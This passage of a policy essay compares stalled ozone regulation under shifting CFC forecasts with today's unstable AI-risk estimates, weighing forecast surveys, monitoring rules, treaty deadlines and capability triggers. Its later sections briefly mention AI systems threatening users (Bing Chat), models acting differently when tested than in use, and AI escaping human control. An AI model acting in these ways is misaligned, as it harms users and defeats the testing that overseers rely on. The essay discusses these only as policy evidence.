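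A critical probability is useful when forecasts are unstable, because a government only needs to judge whether the chance of a serious ozone loss is above or below p*, not whether the eventual loss will be 3 or 16 per cent. That judgement is still difficult, but a revised forecast changes the decision only if it moves the probability across p*.

### What controls would have cost

The cost of controls depended mainly on the product. Most aerosols could use cheap alternatives to CFCs, and the United States had already banned CFCs in most aerosols by 1980. That year Rand published a study of the remaining uses, which Rabin summarised. The table combines the study's findings with the aerosol alternatives described earlier.

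| Use | Options around 1980 |
|---|---|
| Aerosols | Hydrocarbons, compressed gases, pumps, roll-ons |
| Foam manufacture | Recovering and recycling the gas in some plants |
| Solvents | Standards for cleaning equipment |
| Some refrigeration | Other refrigerants |
| Car air conditioning and building insulation | No suitable technical standard |

Rand expected American CFC emissions to more than double by 1990. Requiring every technical measure then feasible would have slowed that growth but not stopped it. The EPA's proposed permits could have gone further, but a rapid end to all uses was not a realistic option in 1980.

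These cost estimates were provisional too. *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions* (Camm, Quinn and colleagues, 1986) revised Rand's work with new prices, a new cost of capital, and information from industry about how well each measure worked. A government that waited could therefore hope to learn more about costs as well as ozone.

Industry figures made controls look more expensive than they were. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman said that businesses directly connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). These figures describe the size of those businesses, not what they would lose under controls. A deodorant maker, for example, could switch propellants and keep selling deodorant. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975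 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed before any federal ban.

But the quick change left DuPont too little time to bring a less harmful aerosol propellant to market. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market and were left with too much factory capacity, which kept CFC prices flat in real terms for over a decade. These losses fell on a few companies and were small relative to the whole economy, but they help explain why the producers resisted a second round of controls.

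### How waiting slowed the search for substitutes

By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too costly. In the early 1980s the forecasts of ozone loss fell, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive", according to Maxwell and Briscoe.

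Heckert was right that substitutes could not compete with CFCs in the market. Companies later expected them to cost 5 to 10 times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, and buyers had little reason to pay extra for a benefit that the whole world would share. But the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. If it made up 1 per cent of the price, for example, a tenfold increase would raise the total price by 9 per cent. Most customers could have afforded the substitutes if everyone had been required to switch.

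The case for waiting depends on learning something useful in the meantime. Governments and industry kept paying for research on the atmosphere. But research on CFC substitutes depended on whether companies expected a market for them, and there was none without the prospect of regulation. Governments that waited without signalling that limits were coming therefore learned less about the cost of controls than they could have.

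Harris argues that regulation can itself be a form of research, because it shows what controls cost. For example, DuPont planned to sell electronics companies a replacement for the solvent CFC-113, but once limits were coming, the companies quickly switched to water-based cleaning or to manufacturing processes that needed no cleaning. Nobody in 1980 could have relied on this, but electronics companies had little reason to look for alternatives while CFC-113 was cheap and legal.

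Developing substitutes also takes time. In 1986 DuPont thought it would take about five years with the right incentives. If a government waited for better science before giving companies those incentives, it would then have to wait about another five years to make deep cuts in CFC use in refrigeration. At the rates calculated earlier for halving releases, a five-year delay would add about 0.4 percentage points of ozone loss on the Academy's 1976 forecast and 1.4 points on its 1979 forecast. Governments could have avoided much of this delay by announcing a date for future limits, even if the limits were conditional on the science.

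Delay can also make later controls more expensive. In the late 1970s, American carmakers planned to put diesel engines in a quarter of their light passenger cars. The EPA had laboratory evidence that diesel fumes could cause cancer but very little evidence from people, and new studies would take about five years. By then, Harris explains, the carmakers might have invested so much that strict limits would be too costly. The EPA went ahead with a moderate standard. The expected demand for diesel cars never appeared, which gave the agency more time to study the danger. With CFCs, each year of waiting added refrigerators, air conditioners and factories that depended on the gases.

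### The choices in 1976, 1980 and 1984

The judgement differs between the three dates because the forecasts, the available controls and the likely harm from waiting all changed. The table's estimates of harm from delay assume a halving of emissions, as in the Academy's 1976 calculation. The 1984 figure is that calculation scaled down to an eventual ozone loss of 3 per cent.

| Year | Central forecast | Cost of a two-year delay | Cheap controls | Deep cuts in harder uses |
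|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7% | at most 0.17 points | Act on aerosols | A short wait was reasonable |
| 1980 | 16.5% | 0.6 points | Freeze production | Prepare, and seek agreement abroad |
| 1984 | 3% | 0.07 points | Limit growth | A wait with a deadline was reasonable |

In 1976 the Academy's short pause made sense for refrigerators and solvents, where a hasty rule could waste large sums and two years of research could help regulators decide how strict to be. The pause was less useful for aerosols, because alternatives were already on sale. The American decision to ban most CFC aerosols and leave other uses unrestricted was a good response to what people knew at the time.

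The case for waiting was weakest in October 1980. The forecast had more than doubled, Rand expected rapid growth, and the EPA had proposed a freeze that it could later relax. The United States could prevent little of the loss by itself, which was a reason to postpone deep American cuts but not to reject a freeze.

The forecast soon began to fall. Rabin noted that a European workshop in January 1981 pointed to an eventual loss of about 10 per cent. That was still more than the 7 per cent that American regulators had considered serious enough to justify the aerosol ban. A reasonable government might have spent less on controls after the revision, but it still had reason to limit the growth of CFCs.

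The economist Martin Bailey made the best economic case for waiting in *Risks, Costs, and Benefits of Fluorocarbon Regulation* (1982). He reported a study from 1980 and concluded that regulation would probably do more harm than good, and that the best time to decide would be about ten years later, when research had reduced the uncertainty. He granted that there was a weak case for a production ceiling. He thought the main danger was that CFCs might have an unexpectedly extreme effect.

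Martin Bailey asked the right question, but his answer depended on two doubtful assumptions. He said that new laboratory data had reduced the forecast of eventual ozone loss to about zero, but the Academy put it at 5 to 9 per cent that same year. He also expected a net benefit from unregulated CFCs, mainly because a warmer climate would save energy. Without these assumptions, ten years was a long time to wait, because on the 1979 forecast the delay would have added nearly 3 percentage points to the ozone loss.

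A production ceiling costs almost nothing if output stays flat. It becomes expensive only if output grows, which is when it does the most good. Output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell at first after 1980, so a worldwide freeze on those two gases would have cost industry very little, although including the faster-growing CFC-113 would have cost more.

By 1984 the official forecast was a strong reason to wait on the harder uses. If the eventual loss was 3 per cent, a two-year delay would add only about 0.07 percentage points of ozone loss. But giving equal weight to the Academy's 1979 and 1984 forecasts would have raised the expected addition to about 0.3 points, more than four times as much.

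Production had also started to grow again, so the sensible choice in 1984 was to limit growth, encourage work on substitutes and postpone the deepest cuts. The treaty negotiations already under way were a useful part of this. By then, the United States had waited more than three years since the EPA's notice without setting a deadline or stating what would end the wait. The lull as a whole was not easy to defend, although a two-year delay starting in 1984 would have been.

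### Supersonic aircraft and the charge of haste

People who doubted the CFC warnings could point to an earlier ozone scare. Around 1970 some scientists warned that exhaust from a fleet of 500 supersonic passenger aircraft would damage the ozone layer. Congress stopped funding the American aircraft, and *Doomsday Déjà Vu* (Lieberman, 1998) says the warnings played a key role. According to IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), a US Department of Transportation research programme reported in 1974 that the effects might be serious and needed more study. Reason reports that scientists later found the aircraft posed no great danger.

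This was a fair reason to treat another ozone warning with some suspicion, but one false alarm is weak evidence about a different chemical. The case for waiting was also stronger for the aircraft than for CFCs. Governments could have grounded a small fleet if it proved harmful, and its exhaust would have left the stratosphere within a few years, whereas cancelling the programme was hard to undo. A ban on CFC aerosols was fairly easy to lift, but the gas would stay in the air for decades.

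In December 1974 Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in aerosols, arguing that it was better to be safe than sorry. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (2019) contends that policymakers should sometimes follow the opposite rule. Being safe rather than sorry worked well for aerosols because people had cheap alternatives, but an immediate ban on refrigerants could have made food less safe and medical care harder to provide.

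Lieberman, who wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considered the controls costly and hasty. He cited a Canadian environment ministry estimate that phasing out all ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the world $235 billion between 1987 and 2060. The EPA put the American cost at $40 billion to $60 billion, and Lieberman put it at $45 billion to $100 billion.

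Those are large sums, but the Canadian figure averages about $3 billion a year for the whole world. They are also the costs of the complete phase-out that governments adopted in the 1990s. In 1988 the EPA estimated that a freeze would cost the United States $7 billion. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and use different prices. Still, the cost of a complete phase-out is not a good argument against the freeze that the EPA proposed in 1980.

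Lieberman's complaint about haste is more persuasive. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might form over the Arctic and extend over North America. Within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. The Arctic hole did not appear that spring. The stock of CFC-using machines was worth about $132 billion, and the earlier deadline raised costs for people whose machines still worked.

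But this is also an argument for starting earlier. A slow transition is cheaper because people can replace equipment as it wears out. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to move away from CFCs. A 20-year transition begun in 1980 would have ended in 2000, the date governments later chose for a complete phase-out and then abandoned as too late. By waiting, governments lost much of the time that would have made the change cheaper.

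Lieberman also argued that the benefits of the controls were largely imaginary. By 1998, he wrote, nobody had shown that ozone loss had caused more skin cancer, and most measurements showed no long-term rise in UV-B. The lack of a demonstrated rise in skin cancer was weak evidence, since cancers typically appear about twenty years after exposure, as Schulz noted in 1975. The UV-B record was better evidence that the harm so far had been modest. But the controls were meant to prevent much larger losses later, and a small effect by 1998 could not show that decades of further growth in CFC use would have been safe.

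### Judging a decision by its outcome

A bad outcome does not show that a decision was bad. In the first example, waiting is clearly the better choice, because it costs 6 units on average and acting costs 10. Yet half the time the danger turns out to be large and waiting costs 12, so anyone who judged the choice only by its result would call it a mistake.

The same standard applies to people who supported controls. If later research had reduced the estimate of eventual ozone loss to 1 per cent, the aerosol ban would still have been a reasonable precaution, because it was cheap and the best estimate at the time was 7 per cent. Likewise, the ozone hole does not make the 1976 pause an error, because Tukey's committee could not have included cloud reactions that nobody had yet connected with ozone loss.

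Outcomes can still help in judging a decision if they draw attention to something that decision-makers knew but ignored. Nobody in 1982 could have predicted what chlorine would do on polar clouds, but the Academy had warned of further surprises, and Martin Bailey had named unexpectedly extreme harm as the main danger. Governments also knew that if such a surprise came, the CFCs already released would stay in the air for decades. They had good reason to take some cheap precautions even while they postponed expensive cuts.

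Hindsight can also bias the test, because anyone who applies it knowing about the ozone hole may set the probability of serious harm too high and conclude that governments should have acted sooner. Judgements made at the time are a safer guide. The EPA rejected wait-and-see in 1980, almost five years before anyone reported the hole, and even Martin Bailey saw some case for a production ceiling. The United States could therefore have defended postponing deep cuts, but it had no comparably good reason to leave growth unlimited for the rest of the lull.

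## What the case implies for unstable estimates of AI risk

Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence. Some researchers think advanced AI systems could escape human control or help people kill on a huge scale, but their estimates of the danger differ far more than the ozone forecasts did. Unstable forecasts were a poor reason to leave CFC growth unlimited. They may also be a poor reason to leave AI unregulated, but that depends on what else the two cases have in common.

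### How far the estimates differ

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

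Other groups give very different answers. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people because they disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes the forecasting website Metaculus.

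| Group | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Digital Watch |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | Digital Watch |
| Sceptical group | AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
| Concerned group | AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
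| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | median about 50% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 3% | *The Economics of p(doom)* |

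These groups answered different questions, and some are unrepresentative, especially the Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. Even so, the pattern of disagreement differs from that for ozone. Independent calculations of ozone loss agreed within a factor of two in 1975, and so did the models at Würzburg in 1987. The ozone forecasts mostly moved together as chemists revised reaction rates. Estimates of AI risk differ most between groups of people, and the concerned group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptics'.

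The institute's slow and rapid scenarios differ by a factor of five, about the same factor by which the Academy's ozone estimate fell between 1979 and 1984. But this difference comes from the future pace of AI, much as the largest uncertainty at Würzburg came from future emissions, and governments can influence both the pace of AI and emissions.

The choice of average also matters. The mean estimate in the 2023 survey is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave high figures. A government that cares about expected harm, and has no reason to trust one researcher more than another, should use the mean. It would then be planning for a higher risk than most of the researchers estimated.

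Predictions of when AI will match people have also moved back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Forecasters brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025, and brought them forward again in early 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* looked at five kinds of expert and found no group's forecasts especially reliable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century at all, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

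These dates can depend heavily on a single measurement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* estimate when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programming today, U the factor at that milestone, and d the time in which u − 1 doubles. The wait is then

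d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, sets u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5 months, which gives a wait of 21 months. But his evidence for u varies widely. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low, while staff at the AI company Anthropic surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With U and d unchanged, the wait is 44 months if u is 1.04 and 13 months if u is 4.

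Kokotajlo also tried extrapolating from company revenue and from the length of tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The European Commission had made a similar point about ozone calculations in 1977.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

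The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a trusted theory, or personal judgement. The first two support estimates of asteroid risk, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and physicists can estimate the effects of a large one. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent and no such theory, so forecasters can rely only on judgement.

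A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show which was better, and under another about a trillion. Debate did not help much either, since few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though the organisers rewarded them for persuading others.

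Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. They think a state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it limits anyone's freedom. They would reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

The ozone forecasts would have passed much of this test. They came from a physical theory, and other scientists could check the calculations. A sound method did not guarantee a reliable number, but it let chemists trace changes in the forecasts to particular reactions. Nobody can explain the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent that way, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI estimates deserve less authority than the ozone forecasts had.

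Unstable estimates of AI risk do not justify governments in assuming that the danger is small. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence about the size of the danger, and the CFC industry relied on a similar one.

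Supporters of strict limits often rely on numerical estimates of AI risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race towards AI far more capable than people, quotes estimates of 20 per cent from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the estimates fall, the supporters' case could weaken as quickly as Barbara Blum's case for a CFC freeze did.

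### Casper and colleagues on the cost of demanding proof

The opposite worry is that governments will wait for evidence that nobody has much reason to produce. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and there are no data on disasters that have never happened. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

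Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that poor understanding can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registration of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

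The two sides are closer than they first appear, and disagree mainly about limits on development. A duty to register a system and report accidents is a small burden if AI turns out to be safe, so it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that suit a wide range of estimates.

Casper and colleagues, following the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, also group ozone with tobacco, acid rain and climate change as cases in which industry used biased science to delay regulation. The CFC producers partly fit this pattern, since they kept extending their wait. But the Academy's committee recommended the first pause, and the forecasts later fell largely because of honest laboratory work. A call for more evidence is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith, though it is more suspicious when it comes without a deadline or a test.

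They also quote a passage in which Oreskes and Conway say that predictions of damage led people to look for it. This is a poor description of how scientists found the ozone hole, because the readings at Halley Bay began long before anyone suspected CFCs. But correcting it helps the case for process rules, since the most important evidence came from routine measurements that did not depend on any theory of the danger. The 15 measures are meant to work the same way.

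The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the problem of acting on uncertain estimates of AI risk the "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that governments cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little has risks of its own. American regulators faced much the same dilemma in 1976, and acted first on the uses of CFCs that had cheap substitutes.

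### How writers on AI use the ozone story

Few writers on AI risk use the ozone case in any detail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars proposing international AI bodies more often cite civil aviation, climate science panels, the physics laboratory CERN and arms control. Those who do mention ozone mostly treat the Montreal Protocol as a model of cooperation and pay little attention to the unstable forecasts that preceded it.

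Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, and at first agreed only to halve CFC consumption. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single international body for advanced AI, cites the CFC phase-out as a precedent but describes scientists discovering that CFCs caused the hole and governments then agreeing to end production. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success partly to a clear scientific consensus. These accounts can wrongly suggest that governments need such a consensus before they can sign a treaty.

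Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the ozone treaty in Montreal on the day it opened, two years after the discovery of the hole, and the rest joined later. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with the ozone scientist Susan Solomon, describes all 198 countries coming together there. The smaller start is more encouraging for AI, because it means that a treaty can begin with the main producers. In *From Ozone to AI*, the centre sums up Solomon's view that people act when a problem is personal, perceptible and practical to solve. CFC aerosols were personal and had practical substitutes, but the United States banned them when nobody could perceive any loss of ozone.

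Grundmann objects to using ozone as a model even for climate policy, because people who do so assume that science drives policy and that governments need a scientific consensus. His warning applies at least as strongly to AI, where scientists disagree more.

### Does AI have a robust core?

The strongest argument for limiting CFCs relied on findings that remained valid through every revision of the forecasts. For AI risk, the closest equivalent is measured growth in AI capabilities. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that AI systems complete at least 80 per cent of the time. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours, so most of the expected rise had already happened.

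Forecasters can predict some of this growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the same forecasters gave human-level AI more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. Their success in predicting test scores is little evidence for the second forecast, because a person can do that well and still be wrong about what capable systems will do.

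For AI, researchers can track something like the stock of CFCs in the air, but they have no good estimate of k, the harm per unit in the ozone formula. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, which may explain part of the disagreement. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, his survey revealed two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Laboratory measurements could narrow the range of k for CFCs, but nobody has an experiment that would settle which camp is right about AI.

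Misbehaviour in existing AI systems is also evidence of risk. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that AI models can alter their behaviour according to context, which makes safety testing harder. This shows that developers do not fully control their systems, but not how often such failures would lead to catastrophe. For CFCs, by contrast, chemists had measured both reactions in the chlorine cycle.

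AI risk also poses a measurement problem that ozone did not, because an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. If it behaves better in tests than in use, more testing of the same kind could make people more confident and less accurate, which would be a case of negative learning.

Missing mechanisms can also make forecasts of AI progress too fast or too slow. The *AI 2027* forecasters found that their model had left out the time needed to retrain systems with new methods, and adding it slowed the predicted progress. The model still leaves out AI's possible contribution to designing and making computer chips, which would speed progress up. Estimates of the danger can also be too low or too high, since researchers may have overlooked ways for AI to cause harm as well as ways for people to prevent it.

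Some claims about AI risk hold even though the estimates are unstable, but they establish less than the corresponding claims about CFCs did. Capabilities are growing quickly, and developers cannot fully predict or control what their systems do. These facts are enough to justify monitoring and preparation, but a government can't determine from them how much progress would be too much.

### Waiting, warning signs and speed

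CFCs stay in the air for decades whatever governments do, but some AI systems can be withdrawn. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, and in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already public. Nobody can recall a model, however, once its developer has let people download it. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that 23 per cent of the best biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those are fully open. About one in seven of the best tools therefore has high potential for misuse and cannot be withdrawn. Option value thus favours early rules more strongly for open release than for models a company can switch off.

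Smaller disasters might give a warning before a catastrophe. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 per cent. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of roughly 31 per cent by 2035. In the rapid scenario, the same experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent.

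A warning seems more likely than not, and some forecasters expected one to lead to protective rules in time. But relying on a warning has the same weakness as waiting for measured ozone loss, because a government would be assuming that the first clear harm will be small and that it can act before the next one. Ozone loss allowed a slow response because even the hole took years to deepen, but the time between AI harms might be short.

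The harm from pausing rule-making also depends on how fast AI advances. By Kokotajlo's figures, AI would reach his programming milestone in 21 months, before a two-year pause ended. His figures may well be wrong, but nobody has a calculation, like the one Tukey's committee made for ozone, showing that waiting two years to make rules for AI would do little harm.

### What restraint would cost

People would probably lose far more from restrictions on AI than they did from restrictions on CFCs. Refrigerators still kept food cold after manufacturers switched to new coolants. Advanced AI has no such substitute, because many of its expected benefits come from the same general ability that worries people. The closest alternative is to keep using existing systems and narrower tools while limiting the most powerful new ones. That would preserve today's benefits but delay or forgo those that only more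 capable systems could bring.

The wide range of risk estimates makes costly AI policies hard to justify by cost-benefit analysis. If a policy removes the same share of the risk under either estimate, its benefits must be about 170 times its costs at the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent for it to break even at the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent. The EPA's figures for the option closest to the Montreal Protocol had about that ratio, but only at a discount rate of 2 per cent. Registration and incident reporting might pass this test because they cost so little, but a halt to development would be much less likely to pass.

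A few companies dominated CFC production, and a few dominate AI because only they can afford to train the most advanced models. But the *AI Risk Spectrum* argues that AI involves more diverse actors, moves faster and has more immediate effects on competition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts China about seven months behind the United States, so the United States could soon lose its lead if it paused alone. CFC makers also had other chemicals to sell, whereas some AI companies depend almost entirely on AI.

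### Comparing policies when people disagree about the danger

The Würzburg scientists could rank treaties without agreeing on how much ozone the world would lose. Governments could try the same with AI by giving both sceptical and concerned experts a fixed list of policies and asking how much each would change the risk. The institute's slow and rapid scenarios are a start, but they differ in the rate of progress rather than in policy.

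Monitoring rules would probably be better than doing nothing in both groups, but a limit on development might not be. The proposal for an agreement on superintelligence treats a halt as necessary to avoid extinction, while Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. In the ozone case, a change in k affected how much a stricter treaty would help but never made it harmful. With AI, people disagree about whether the strictest policies would help at all, so the Würzburg method works for cheap measures but not for the most expensive ones.

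Better forecasts of AI progress may not settle estimates of AI risk. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, rather than about when it will arrive. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, research on what such systems do and whether controls work would be more useful than another survey about when they will arrive.

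### Deadlines, triggers and reviews

The easiest lesson to apply to AI is that a pause needs a deadline and a test, whether it is a pause in making rules, like the one Tukey's committee recommended, or a pause in building AI. A government that postpones limits on AI should say when it will decide and what evidence would change its mind.

Finke applies the idea to a treaty that limits the computing power used to train any AI system. The limit would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation would then set the conditions for raising it in steps. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest large data centre so far. A limit on computing power would not stop progress, because developers would still find better methods and data. The aerosol ban had the same weakness, since other uses of CFCs could still grow.

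Such a treaty must also specify what happens if its members cannot agree. A deadlock ends the limit if members must vote to extend it, but keeps it in place if they must first agree that the conditions for raising it have been met. The Montreal Protocol was easier to tighten than to relax, which suited CFCs because they had substitutes. An AI treaty needs a more realistic way to relax its limits, because a mistaken restriction on AI could do much more harm than one on CFCs. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the Montreal Protocol, set conditions for ending the agreement altogether.

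Governments and companies can also set triggers in advance. AAP quotes praise for the safety report's attention to dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises certain safeguards if a system passes a certain test. This is better than waiting for measured ozone loss, because the safeguards start when a system shows a dangerous ability, before that ability causes damage, much as CFC limits could start when chlorine reaches a set level. But if systems behave differently in tests than in use, the threshold needs a wide safety margin.

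The European Union's AI Act combines some of these features. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues counted nine of their 15 evidence-producing measures as fully adopted by the EU and five as partly adopted. The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Some forecasters in the institute's survey thought these powers could lead to the first official restriction on the release of an AI model. The median expert estimated a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would impose such a restriction by 2030.

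Reviews are useful only if someone has produced new evidence for them to consider, and waiting alone may not produce it, as DuPont's abandoned search for CFC substitutes suggests. A limit that rises when safety improves would give AI companies a reason to pay for safety research. Finke warns that it would also give them a reason to satisfy the condition on paper, even if their systems had not become safer. People with no stake in the result should therefore check it, as Rowland and his colleagues checked the CFC makers' emission figures.
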